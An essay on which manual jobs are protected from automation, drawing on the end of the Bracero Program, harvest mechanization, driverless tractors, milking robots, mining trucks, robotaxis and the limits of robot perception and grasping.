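The end of the Bracero Program is the best chance to see what employers do when manual labor suddenly becomes scarce. In a typical year in the 1950s, the program brought over 300,000 Mexican workers into the US. The US government ended it on December 31, 1964, mainly to improve pay and conditions for domestic farm workers.

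Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether ending the bracero program raised farm wages. They compared changes in farm wages and employment before and after the program ended across states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. Six states had high exposure, 17 had low exposure and 23 had none, according to NBER's summary, *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017). If losing the braceros had raised pay, wages should have risen more in the high-exposure states. The study found no measurable effect on domestic workers' wages or employment.

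A standard model predicts higher wages when nearly half a million workers leave, provided that employers keep growing the same crops in the same way. Instead, growers bought machines sooner where they existed, as in cotton and tomatoes, and tended to grow less of the crops that had none. Both changes reduced their need to raise wages to attract domestic workers.

Older estimates for individual crops suggest what the second response looked like. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) describes the economist Donald Wise's work on winter melons and strawberries, neither of which had a usable machine. For melons, he estimated that production fell by 23% and total employment by 22%, while wages rose by 67% and growers hired many more domestic workers. If these estimates are right, wages fared far better than jobs where there was no machine. But Clemens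 and colleagues point out that Wise's figures come from a simulation, so they are weak evidence against the finding on wages. In Michigan, growers of pickling cucumbers planted less in 1965 and 1966, then expanded again as a mechanical harvester spread.

The study's one prominent critic, Kaestner (2020), argued in *Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms* that the data were too poor to detect an effect reliably and called the conclusion "tentative at best". He also suggested that illegal migrants might have replaced the braceros, in which case labor never became scarce. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2020), in *Comment on Kaestner, "Revisiting the Bracero Guest Worker Reforms"*, replied that no such wave of migration occurred in 1965 and that the original paper already contained the robustness checks he asked for.

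Collins, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) have since rerun the analysis in *A Reproducibility Assessment of "Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy"* and got the same results from the original data. The findings also held when they changed the base year, used a newer statistical method and treated missing data differently. But the margins of error are wide, so the analysis is good evidence against a large rise in farm wages and much weaker evidence that the effect was exactly zero. It also averages across whole states, so it could miss a raise for melon pickers in a state that mostly grew cotton.

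Patent evidence supports the explanation about machines. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, searched the text of American patents for harvesting and mowing equipment from 1948 to 1985 and matched 2,563 of them to 16 crops. After 1964, patenting rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on foreign workers, compared with those that had relied least, and it stayed high for more than 15 years. The effect was stronger for the kinds of work that took the most labor. Yet farm values fell more in the counties that lost more braceros, at least within the states that had taken part in the program, so growers would apparently have been better off keeping the cheap labor, even with the new machines.

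Patents do not always lead to a working machine, though. Foreign workers made up 55% of seasonal labor in lettuce, the highest share of any crop in San's sample, yet crews still cut it by hand. Public money didn't guarantee success either. One engineer recalled in Fruit Growers News (2011) that by 1970 ten federal engineers, himself included, and sixteen more at universities were working on fruit harvesting. An article published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors less immigration, calls 1960 to 1975 a period of "relatively massive mechanization" but reports that harvest labor per acre across all horticultural crops had fallen by only 20% by 1976.

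### Why people still pick strawberries, apples and lettuce

Machines harvest many specialty crops (fruit, vegetables, nuts and nursery plants). Huffman cites an estimate from 2000 that machines harvested 75% of vegetables and melons and 55% of fruit. Whether a crop is picked by machine depends mainly on whether it will be processed or sold fresh, so the same kind of fruit can be picked by machine for one use and by hand for the other. Shoppers will not buy bruised apples, but machines can shake tart cherries off the tree in Michigan, bruising some of them, because the cherries go straight to processing.

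Strawberries are hard to harvest by machine because the fruit is delicate, grows close to the ground and ripens unevenly, so pickers have to return to the same plants repeatedly and choose which berries to take. Huffman put the cost of hand harvesting at about $615 a ton, compared with $28 for machine-harvested tomatoes. Automation could therefore save growers a lot of money, but nobody has bred a strawberry plant whose whole crop can be harvested in one pass. Growers have mechanized the carrying instead. *Emerging Change in Strawberry Harvest Technology* (Rosenberg 2004) describes a machine that took over much of the low-skilled part of the job, while people still had to find, judge and pick the fruit.

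Lettuce crews cut the heads and then trim, wrap and pack them, increasingly on a platform that moves through the field with the crew. UC ANR (2013), the University of California's farm advisory service, notes that trimming and wrapping can take much longer than picking, so a machine that only picks may not save much labor. To save more, an inventor has to mechanize the whole sequence or change the lettuce product that stores sell.

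Apples are hard for robots to pick partly because they are often hidden. *Mechanization Efforts in Fruit Harvesting*, by Vougioukas, Karkee and colleagues, breaks robotic picking into five steps: detecting the fruit, reaching it, detaching it, pulling the arm back and conveying the fruit to the bin. The share of fruit that the robot picks successfully is the product of the success rates at each step. If every step works 95% of the time, the robot harvests 0.95^5, or about 77%, of the crop and misses or damages the rest. As of 2025, growers had not adopted any harvesting robot commercially for tree fruit.

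Growers can make fruit easier to find by changing the tree. In a "fruiting wall", they train branches along wires so that the canopy is often less than two feet deep and under 12 feet high. From one viewpoint, a camera can see an estimated 40–70% of the fruit on a citrus tree, but 78–92% of the apples on a V-shaped trellis. Human pickers also work faster in such orchards, and one study of Fuji apples found about 20% more fruit on V-shaped trees. So growers have a reason to rebuild their orchards even if they never buy a robot, and rebuilding makes a robot's job easier.

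Replanting an orchard to suit a machine takes time, because the trees can bear fruit for decades and few growers will pull out healthy ones for a machine that is unproven, whereas a tomato grower can switch in a season. Old apple orchards therefore protect pickers' jobs for as long as the orchards are profitable to keep.

Redesign can also fail, as it did with Florida oranges. Florida grows oranges mainly for juice, which ought to suit a machine, but ripe oranges cling to the branches and hard shaking damages the tree. Late-season Valencia trees also carry next year's young fruit at harvest time. Researchers developed a chemical to loosen only the ripe oranges, but regulators had not approved it by 2012. Then a disease called citrus greening weakened the trees, and growers became reluctant to shake them. Machine harvesting peaked at about 7% of the acreage in 2008–09 and declined afterward.

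Cheap labor protects hand picking, as it once protected some farm jobs from the tractor. USDA ERS's *Labor-Intensive U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Industry Competes in a Global Market* lists import competition among the factors that determine how growers respond to higher wages. If wages rise and no machine is available, production may move abroad. Wages can also fall. According to Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, the government cut required pay for farm guest workers from $15–20 an hour in 2025 to $8–14 in 2026, although many states have higher minimum wages.

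### What redesign would mean for plumbing, wiring and nursing

A job that is hard for machines is protected only until the product, the site or the price of labor changes. Whether robots can replace plumbers may depend partly on whether plumbing can be redesigned to suit them, as breeders changed the tomato to suit mechanical harvesters.

Pipes in an old house, like apples in a bushy tree, are hidden and arranged differently each time. But a builder could order complete bathrooms from a factory, where the pipes go into identical frames on an open bench, and pay a plumber only to connect each unit on site. That would reduce plumbing work on site without requiring a robot that can work under a sink. Factories could also supply wall panels with the wiring already inside and plugs at the edges. People might still do much of the factory work, but the jobs would leave the building site and perhaps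 the region, as tomato picking left the Midwest.

Prefabrication would affect new buildings first. Houses last even longer than orchards, and few owners would replace one just to save on plumbing, so repair work in existing buildings looks much better insulated than installation in new ones. "The skilled trades" is therefore too broad a category, since an electrician who traces faults in old houses is much better protected than one with the same license who wires new apartment blocks. High labor costs also give builders a reason to pay for prefabrication, just as rising farm wages gave farmers a reason to buy tractors.

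Hospitals and drug makers can change treatments to need less nursing, much as breeders changed crops to suit machines. If a tablet replaces an infusion, neither a nurse nor a machine has to find a vein. Wearable sensors can replace some of the rounds nurses make to take readings, and letting patients recover at home reduces the number of nurses needed on the ward overnight. These changes remove tasks without a robot nurse, but as with lettuce, the time saved depends on how much of the shift those tasks filled.

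Other parts of nursing are more like picking strawberries. Lifting a frail person or washing someone who is confused and frightened means handling a body that is different every time and easily hurt. Canneries accepted bruised fruit, which is largely why machines could take over their crops so early. Hospitals can't accept similar harm to patients, so a machine would have to be nearly as gentle as a nurse before it could take over this work.

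## What farm robots can do today

In the spring of 2026, Quint Pottinger planted 2,000 acres in Kentucky with nobody in the tractor. He was the first American farmer to plant an entire crop this way, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026). But people still pick fresh apples by hand. Farm robots have so far done best in large, open fields, where earlier machines had already replaced most hand labor, so they first threaten the people who drive those machines.

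| Task | Stage in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tillage (working the soil before planting) | On sale | Set up the tool, move between fields, deal with obstacles |
| Planting row crops | Early use | Refill seed, check the cameras |
| Spraying row crops | On sale, with a driver | Drive the sprayer |
| Weeding vegetables | On sale | Drive or supervise the machine, hoe what it misses |
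| Milking | Long established | Look after the cows and the machine |
| Scouting and counting fruit | In use | Correct the counts and decide what to do |
| Spraying and mowing in orchards | Mostly pilots | Most of the driving |
| Picking tree fruit | Trials | Nearly all of the picking |

### Driverless tractors

A driverless tractor has to stay on its path and avoid hitting anything. Satellite positioning keeps the tractor on its path, and farmers used it for steering long before tractors were driverless. In *Is the crop robotics market maturing?* (Daily, 2026), the investor Michael Rose describes navigation for row-crop tractors and combines as "fully commercialized".

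Detecting obstacles is newer. The tractor maker John Deere sells a kit that puts 16 cameras on the cab roof to give a full view around the tractor and the tool behind it (John Deere (2025)). The farmer drives to a field he has already mapped, sets the tool, gets out and lets the tractor start work. If the cameras detect something in the way, he looks at the video on his phone and can send the tractor around it. He can also change the tractor's speed or adjust the tool from his phone (AgriNews, *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025)).

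In 2025 Deere offered the system only for tillage, and only in Midwestern corn and soybean fields. Many farmers first saw it working at scale that season, according to Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025). John Deere (2026) has since added more tillage tools, including a ripper that breaks up deep soil. Farmers can fit the cameras to many tractors built since about 2020, so driverless tillage could spread much faster than tractors did, since a farmer in 1925 had to replace his horses to use one.

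A driverless tractor can get more done than a person at the same speed by working longer hours. A Deere manager quoted in AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying* describes an operator sitting in the machine for 12 hours a day and perhaps finishing one or two fields. Pottinger's tractor planted from about 6 a.m. until around midnight. At the same speed, an 18-hour day covers 50% more ground than a 12-hour day.

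If the eight rows of Pottinger's planter were 30 inches apart, the tractor moved at 5 miles an hour, and turning and refilling took up 30% of the time, it would plant about 8.5 acres an hour and need about 235 hours for the 2,000 acres. That is 13 days at 18 hours a day, or 20 days with a driver working 12 hours a day. Driving itself, the tractor would save roughly six weeks of full-time work a year, minus the time he spent refilling the planter and checking the cameras.

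This tractor did not directly replace a driver, because the family had already cut employees, fertilizer and equipment after three years of drought. After talking with the lender, Pottinger had to choose between cutting costs further and quitting farming. He bought a driverless kit, a smaller tractor and a smaller planter. A farmer who pays a driver by the hour wants to cover as much ground as possible each hour, which favors huge machines. A small driverless tractor can make up for its size by working longer.

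Pottinger still uses a driver in the combine at harvest. Harvesting is harder to automate fully because the machine has to adjust to the crop as it moves and unload grain while other vehicles work around it. But software is taking over much of the skilled work. Deere's newer combines use satellite images and forward-facing cameras to set their speed by the density of the crop ahead, and a company specialist told AgriNews that this raised productivity by 20%. Other features turn the combine at the end of a row and spread the grain evenly in the cart. Deanna Kovar, a Deere executive, said the technology lets combines run at full capacity "even with newer operators behind the wheel", according to AgTechNavigator's *John Deere highlights automation advancements, Brazilian innovation at investor day* (2025). That could lower experienced operators' pay well before combines become driverless, because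 farmers have less reason to pay extra for skill the machine supplies.

Many manufacturers expect partly driverless machines to come before driverless farms. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) summarizes an industry report in which the likely next step is a tractor that a farmer drives to the field and then leaves to work alone. The report lists price, poor mobile coverage and farmers' doubts as obstacles. Hexagon, which produced the report, sells positioning equipment for such tractors, so the savings it promises are less convincing than the obstacles it lists.

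### Five tractors at U.S. Sugar

In May 2026 U.S. Sugar, a Florida farming company, announced what it called the largest commercial use of autonomous tractors in the American sugar industry. The fleet has five tractors. McCullough, in *US Sugar deploys fleet of autonomous John Deere tractors in Florida*, writes that the fleet works across the company's 255,000 acres, but that figure is the size of the whole farm. U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar* sets out a ten-year timeline for spreading the technology across the company's land.

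The tractors prepare land for sugarcane and cultivate it, up to 24 hours a day, but they don't cut the cane. One operator at a command station oversees several tractors at once. The company tested the system for 18 months before expanding it, so it is now in commercial use.

U.S. Sugar has not published how many driver-hours it expects to save, but we can estimate them by assuming that each hour of driverless work replaces one hour of driving, one operator watches all five tractors whenever they run, and a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year. The main uncertainty is how many hours the tractors run.

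| Use of each tractor | Tractor-hours a year, all five | Operator hours | Driver-hours saved | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours a day, 100 days | 6,000 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 2.4 |
| 20 hours a day, 150 days | 15,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 6 |
| 24 hours a day, every day | 43,800 | 8,760 | 35,040 | 17.5 |

The middle row is the most plausible, since land preparation is seasonal and tractors need fuel and repairs. The bottom row is an upper limit that no real fleet would reach. If the tractors also needed a helper in the field at all times, the middle estimate would fall to 9,000 hours, or 4.5 jobs. Even the upper limit is less than 1% of U.S. Sugar's roughly 2,000 jobs.

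The effect on tractor driving could still be large. If one operator can watch n tractors, driver-hours fall by a fraction of 1 − 1/n, which is 80% for five tractors and 90% for ten. If the company did all its land preparation this way, it would eliminate most of the driving work, even though the first five tractors hardly affect its payroll.

U.S. Sugar says it is working to keep all current employees by training them for other roles. That would protect its current drivers but not the occupation, because the company could still stop hiring new drivers. The American farm workforce shrank partly in this way, as young people stopped joining it.

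### Spraying and weeding

Camera-guided spraying is already common, but it mainly saves chemicals. Deere's See & Spray system has cameras along the boom, the long arm that carries the spray nozzles. A person still drives the sprayer, while onboard computers identify weeds in the images and open only the nozzles above them. According to John Deere (2025), the system scans more than 2,500 square feet a second, or more than 200 acres an hour, at up to 15 miles an hour.

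Farmers used John Deere's See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of the affected herbicides by nearly half on average. Oklahoma Farm Report's *John Deere’s See & Spray Cuts Herbicide Use in Half* reports over 1,000 machines, or roughly 5,000 acres each. Deere charged $5 an acre where a crop was growing, so using it on 5,000 such acres would have cost $25,000 for the year. Deere also reports higher soybean yields in trials it sponsored. Farmers can check the herbicide savings against their bills, but the yield gain is harder to check because it varies with the weather and the field.

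By August 2026, a third of the sprayers on order in North America had See & Spray, nearly double the previous year's adoption, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere's Q3 2026 results* (2026). These are orders for new sprayers, so the share among all sprayers in use is lower. The figures are also weak evidence about jobs, because a farm can adopt the system and keep the same number of drivers.

Weeding robots are more of a threat to hand labor, because crews still hoe many vegetable fields, especially organic ones. A typical machine photographs the bed as it passes, and software labels each plant as crop or weed. The machine then cuts the weeds, sprays them individually or burns them with a laser. A laser has to stay on each weed's growing point long enough to destroy it, so weedier fields take longer. Many of these machines travel behind an ordinary tractor, so a grower who replaces a hoeing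 crew may still need a driver.

Western Growers' *2025* (2026), a farm trade group's review of the year, lists laser weeding among the advances but calls the year mixed for farm robotics and stresses that growers buy machines only for a clear financial return. Precision Farming Dealer's *Where the 2025 Funding Went* reports that a food company bought weeding-robot technology for its own use. A company that grows or buys large amounts of produce can keep such a machine busy, but a small grower may not be able to. Prices and features change quickly, and the first advice in Anderson's *Robotic Weeding* (2026), a guide for crop advisers, is to check that the information is still current.

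In vineyards and orchards, robots mostly do work that would otherwise require a person on a tractor. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes six electric Thorvald machines treating 200 acres of organic vineyard in northern California at night. Each weighs about 900 pounds and carries ultraviolet lamps that damage the DNA of mildew on the vines. The vineyard's owner began this as a pilot, but another California winery had already used the same machines for three seasons and expanded their use to more than 600 acres in May 2026. A person in the field still controls the equipment. Kubota and the software company Agtonomy are also still piloting a driverless tractor for spraying and mowing in orchards (Martin, 2026, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*).

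### Milking

Robots have been milking cows for decades. In 2019, when California's workplace safety board turned down a request to allow driverless tractors, its staff gave the robotic milker as an example of a truly autonomous farm machine (Cal/OSHA Standards Board).

A cow walks into a milking robot's stall when she wants to, usually for the feed. An electronic tag identifies her, and the machine lets her out if she has been milked too recently. Otherwise a laser or camera locates her teats, and an arm cleans them and attaches the milking cups. Sensors measure the flow of milk from each teat so that each cup comes off at the right time, and they check the milk for signs of infection.

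Milking robots work partly because farmers adapt the job to the machine. The cow comes to the robot and stands in a narrow stall, in roughly the same position every time. Farmers can also stop breeding from cows whose udders don't suit the cups, just as tomato breeders selected plants that suited mechanical harvesters.

One milking robot commonly serves about 60 cows. A family with 120 cows can therefore buy two and stop getting up before dawn to milk, but a dairy with 3,000 cows would need 50. Large dairies can instead hire a few workers to attach the cups as cows pass through a milking parlor. Robots can do the task at these dairies too, but the lower the workers' wages, the harder it is for robots to pay for themselves.

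### Counting fruit

Scouting means checking a crop for pests, weeds and disease, or estimating the size of the coming harvest. A camera on a drone or vehicle can photograph every row, while a person might check a few dozen trees. Software then counts the apples it detects and estimates how many the camera missed. Scouting mostly involves recognizing things in images, so better AI should improve it faster than it improves picking.

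A manager who knows the orchard may still have to correct the camera's apple count. For example, if the camera counts too many apples, the manager might get closer to the true number by cutting the count by 14%. An overcount of that size would matter because growers use the harvest forecast to decide how many bins to order and how many pickers to hire.

If the camera miscounts by a similar amount every year, its maker could remove the error by comparing past counts with actual harvests. The manager's advantage lasts longer if the correction varies between orchards for reasons nobody records.

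Interviews at farms that are still adopting such tools can't show the long-run effect on jobs. Managers who don't yet trust a camera also keep their own counts, so the tool adds work at first. Early adopters may also differ from other farms, and researchers can't interview people a farm never hired. Interviews with tomato growers in the late 1960s, for example, would have missed the jobs that sorters later lost to electronic sensors. To find the long-run effect, researchers would need to track employment per ton of fruit for years after the tools became routine, on farms with and without them, and count the farms that closed.

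### Robot pickers and guest workers

Vougioukas and colleagues reported that robots for picking tree fruit had not reached commercial use by 2025. Even a robot that succeeds 95% of the time at each of its five steps harvests only about 77% of the crop.

Speed matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a person picks an apple every 1.5 seconds, while a robot arm needs 5 seconds for each attempt and succeeds 77% of the time. The arm then averages about 6.5 seconds per picked apple, so it would take more than four arms to match one person. These speeds are assumptions, but they show why a video of a robot gently picking an apple is little evidence of whether growers will buy it.

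The robot also has to compete with cheap labor. Many American growers hire through the H-2A program, which lets them bring in foreign workers for seasonal jobs when they can't find enough in the country. The Department of Labor certified about 385,000 H-2A positions in fiscal 2024, although growers didn't fill all of them. Growers must generally cover the workers' travel and housing and pay at least a required hourly wage, which the government cut from $15–20 in 2025 to $8–14 in 2026.

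Assuming travel, housing and recruitment add $5 an hour to the middle of each wage range ($17.50 and $11), a worker costs $13,500 for a 600-hour harvest season at the 2025 wage and $9,600 at the 2026 wage. If a robot lasts five years and repairs, power and interest cost another 10% of its price each year, its yearly cost is 30% of its price. To break even, it would have to cost no more than $45,000 for each picker it replaces at the 2025 wage, or $32,000 at the 2026 wage.

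With more than four arms per picker, that leaves about $10,400 for each arm at the 2025 wage and $7,400 at the 2026 wage, which must also cover the arm's share of the cameras and the vehicle. A robot that worked 1,200 hours a season, by picking at night or moving between regions, could cost twice as much. But the estimate excludes the wages of anyone who supervises the robot and the cost of the fruit it bruises or misses.

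The pay cut alone lowers the break-even price by 29%. It matters less in states with high minimum wages, where growers can't legally pay the new federal rates. In other states, the lower pay protects picking jobs from robots.

Even a short delay in harvest can reduce the quality of fruit, and a long one can ruin the whole crop (Washington State University, 2025). A careful grower would therefore want a crew in reserve during a robot's first seasons, in case it breaks down. Under H-2A rules, an employer must offer workers at least three quarters of the hours in their contract, so a reserve crew costs nearly as much as a working one, and a robot that is only fairly reliable may save the grower almost nothing.

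### Companies that failed

Investors have funded many farm robots that growers could not rely on for long. The consulting firm The Mixing Bowl counts the companies in the field every two years, and Daily reports that its 2026 survey included 400, up 25% from 2024. Of those, 36% were newcomers. A fifth of the companies in the 2024 survey had left the market, so a grower who bought from one that year had perhaps a one in five chance of seeing it leave within two years.

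Monarch Tractor, a California maker of electric tractors that could drive themselves, was one of the best-funded failures. It raised more than $240 million and reached a valuation above $500 million, according to Shipp's *Monarch Tractor's Rise and Reset*. In November 2025 it gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers. Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, then bought its technology, according to people familiar with the deal cited in Transport Topics' *Caterpillar Buys Autonomous Electric Tractor Firm Monarch*.

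Monarch's failure is weak evidence that driverless tractors don't work, because the company was trying to build a new electric tractor as well as the software to drive it. In its closing statement, it blamed the "unforeseen challenges" of building and scaling a new tractor (Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor releases statement following reports of shutting down*). Deere avoids much of that risk by adding cameras to tractors it already sells and services. Monarch's software may not stay on farms, since Equipment World expects Caterpillar, which left the farm equipment market in 2002, to use it in construction machines (*Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor*).

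Failures like this slow adoption even where the machine works, because growers need parts and repairs for years. According to Wine Industry Advisor's *Media Invited to 2026 Crop Robotics Landscape Launch* (2026), a central challenge for the sector is turning working prototypes into equipment that growers can buy, service and rely on. Sales by established manufacturers are therefore a better sign of what will happen to jobs than the number of startups or demonstrations.

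### California's rule on driverless tractors

California is the main American test of whether law can protect farm driving jobs. A rule from the 1970s requires a person at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine while it is moving. According to The Mendocino Voice, that person may stand elsewhere on the machine if it goes no faster than 2 miles an hour and the controls are within 10 feet. A grower who follows the rule still pays one person per machine, so a driverless tractor saves almost no labor.

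The state wrote the rule to prevent injuries, not to preserve jobs. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes a memo from the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, that allows driverless machines when no workers are in the danger zone, which in practice means in empty fields. Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner thinks the memo allows night work such as Thorvald's, but Cal/OSHA had not confirmed this by the end of August 2026.

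The Cal/OSHA Standards Board has refused twice to change the rule. It turned down a petition in 2019 for lack of safety data and another, from Monarch, in 2022. On the second petition, its staff noted that federal workplace rules don't specifically address driverless farm equipment and that the state's rules for self-driving cars don't apply to farm equipment on private land. The board asked its staff to follow a trial Monarch was running under a special exemption, but the company has since collapsed.

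A committee of growers, manufacturers, unions and researchers then met three times but could not agree. Unions wanted data from California farms before changing the rule. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, said that nobody could legally collect that data while the rule stood. Accident records rarely separate driverless tractors from ordinary ones, so the lack of reported injuries doesn't show that the machines are safe. But driving a tractor also has risks, including rollovers and exposure to pesticides, so keeping the driver isn't necessarily safer.

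Cal/OSHA staff have suggested four options. The state could allow only light, slow machines near people, require a safety driver or observer during tests, approve each machine before sale, or leave the rule alone. By the end of August 2026, the state had not formally proposed any change. Even the existing rule only partly protects drivers' jobs, because growers can move some tasks to empty fields at night and manufacturers can sell machines in other states.

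### Which farm workers are insulated

Equipment operators on row-crop farms are the least insulated from automation. Machines can already till without them, and Pottinger's season shows that they can plant too. Harvesting will take longer to automate, and so will repairing machines, refilling them and moving them on public roads. Cheaper field work is unlikely to create enough new driving work to offset the loss, because demand for crops responds little to price. The number of hired operators may fall more slowly than the technology allows, since farmers and their families work about half of all farm hours and will often use a driverless tractor to free their own time. Operators who can also fix the machines and supervise several at once have the best prospects, but each farm will need fewer of them.

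Pickers of fresh apples and strawberries are better protected from machines, probably for some years. AI is likely to improve fruit detection quickly, but robots also need an arm that is fast, gentle and cheap, and the short harvest season leaves an expensive robot idle for most of the year. Pickers' pay is much less protected, because growers can hire guest workers at a lower required wage than in 2025 and imports limit how much growers can raise prices. That low pay can help preserve the job, since it gives growers less reason to buy robots. Workers who hoe vegetables are more exposed than pickers, since a machine doesn't have to keep a weed intact.

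Robots already milk cows commercially, so dairy workers who only attach milking cups are no longer insulated from automation. Low wages and the cost of rebuilding barns are the main things slowing adoption. Much of the work of caring for animals is still insulated. Helping with a difficult birth or treating a lame cow is harder to automate because the animal may resist and the problem differs each time. Health alerts from milking robots may add to this work by identifying sick cows earlier, but a dairy that switches to robotic milking will probably still need fewer workers.

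Farm managers are the best insulated of the four groups, because they combine many sources of information and are responsible when a decision goes wrong. Better cameras and tractors that can be monitored by phone could still let one manager run more land. That would reduce the number of managers if farms merged, as they did after the Second World War. Driverless machines might also discourage mergers by making small equipment profitable again, which Pottinger is counting on. One farm's first season is too little evidence to tell which effect will be larger.

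## What robots can do in construction, mining, driving and care

Robots' clumsiness protects some manual jobs much better than others. Geoffrey Hinton's advice to become a plumber depends on robots staying clumsy for a long time, and they are still clumsy in kitchens and crawl spaces. But driving is manual work too, and robots drive most of the haul trucks at some mines and carry hundreds of thousands of taxi passengers a week.

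### Why physical work is hard to automate

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Replacing a valve under a sink, for example, is hard for a robot because it has to work out where everything is, grip the valve, push or turn it with the right force, and cope when something unexpected happens.

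AI models have become good at interpreting images, but they still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The top five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got four versions of it right four times each.

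Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring problem. More reasoning time raised the consistent score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision.

A person working alone got about 91% of this test's original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores. But people did best on the visual questions, where models did worst, and a robot would struggle to fix a sink if it misjudged which side of the pipe the nut was on. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people find easy.

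Plumbers also have to reason about what they can't see. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers from 24 AI models by cause. In 53% of them the model misread what was visible, and in 41% it failed to infer something that was not shown, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Only 5% were errors of logic.

Grasping is hard because a picture doesn't show how an object will behave once a robot grips it. A nut may be loose or rusted solid, and cloth or cable changes shape as it moves. Success rates therefore vary widely between tasks that look similar. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, on a standard set of simulated tasks. The model pushed buttons successfully every time, closed a jar 87% of the time and screwed in a light bulb 53% of the time, but it never fitted a part onto a square peg.

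To fit parts together, a robot has to control how hard it presses. A robot arm that holds its position behaves roughly like a spring, so the force it applies is its stiffness times its position error. If the stiffness is 200 newtons per millimeter, an error of one millimeter presses on the part with 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms, which could crack a plastic fitting. An arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimeter would press gently, but a two-kilogram wrench would make it sag by 2 centimeters. Engineers address this by measuring forces and changing the stiffness many times a second. This requires good sensors and some idea of what the contact should feel like, both of which a plumber gets from his hands.

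Rare events matter most in jobs where a mistake can kill. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly one fatal crash per 60 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 180 million miles without a fatal crash before its operator could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. A company with 25 trucks would need decades to drive that far. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, does it in 45 weeks, though in lighter vehicles and mostly on slower roads.

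Robots also have far less training data than chatbots. Live in the Future, a website whose estimates are rough, puts the largest public robot dataset at about 1 million recorded attempts at tasks, compared with some 13 trillion words and word fragments for an older language model. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one recording contains many images and movements, but robot data is still scarce because people have to operate robots to produce most of it. At the site's estimate of $5–50 per recording, 100 million recordings would cost between $500 million and $5 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that, so the shortage probably isn't a permanent barrier.

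### Driverless trucks in mines

Haul trucks avoid most of these difficulties. They touch nothing delicate, and they follow repeatable routes on private roads where the mine controls the other traffic. S&P Global (2023) reported nearly 1,600 driverless haul trucks at surface mines worldwide in May 2023. By 2025 there were more than 3,800, and China had overtaken Australia as the largest user (Evans, *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*). One Chinese supplier, CiDi, had shipped more than 1,900 by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*).

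At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in the Pilbara, in Western Australia, more than 90% of the trucks are driverless. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the nearby Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, and that they have moved over 500 million tonnes. The Pilbara is hot, dusty and remote, so working outdoors in harsh conditions did not protect these drivers from automation.

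A truck that runs around the clock needs 8,760 hours of driving a year, which is more than four full-time jobs. A fleet of 41, like the one at BHP's South Flank mine, would need about 180 drivers. That is consistent with plans at neighbouring Mining Area C, where BHP told staff in August 2026 that it would cut jobs as driverless trucks arrived. Industry sources quoted in Rauso's *BHP to sack workers at massive Mining Area C mine* estimated the cuts at up to about 10% of 1,596 workers, or 160 people, before subtracting anyone BHP moves to another role.

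Australian mines have usually found other work for trained staff because labor was scarce, according to Mining Magazine. At Newmont's Boddington gold mine, many former drivers now supervise machines from a control room, while others left rather than retrain. As at U.S. Sugar, redeployment helps the current drivers but does not protect the occupation. An Australian skills body expects the number of truck drivers, together with welders and flame cutters, to fall by more than 10% by 2028. Mechanics and blasting crews are better off because their work is less predictable. Underground mines will probably stay only partly automated for the foreseeable future.

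### Robotaxis and freight trucks

Robotaxis now operate at scale on city streets, which are much less controlled than mines. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer questions that the software sends in uncertain situations, but they don't drive the cars, and the software can reject their answers.

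Those 70 assistants work a combined 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A human driver would need at least 20 minutes for the average trip, including the wait between passengers. Driving therefore takes over 90% less labor, though this excludes the people Waymo employs to clean, charge and recover its cars. The remaining jobs may also be far from the cars. Some remote assistants work overseas, which worries Senator Ed Markey for safety and security reasons (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

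The effect on human drivers is visible but small so far. Quartz reports that drivers in five metropolitan areas with robotaxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationwide. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Both findings come from the data company Gridwise, which acknowledges in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets.

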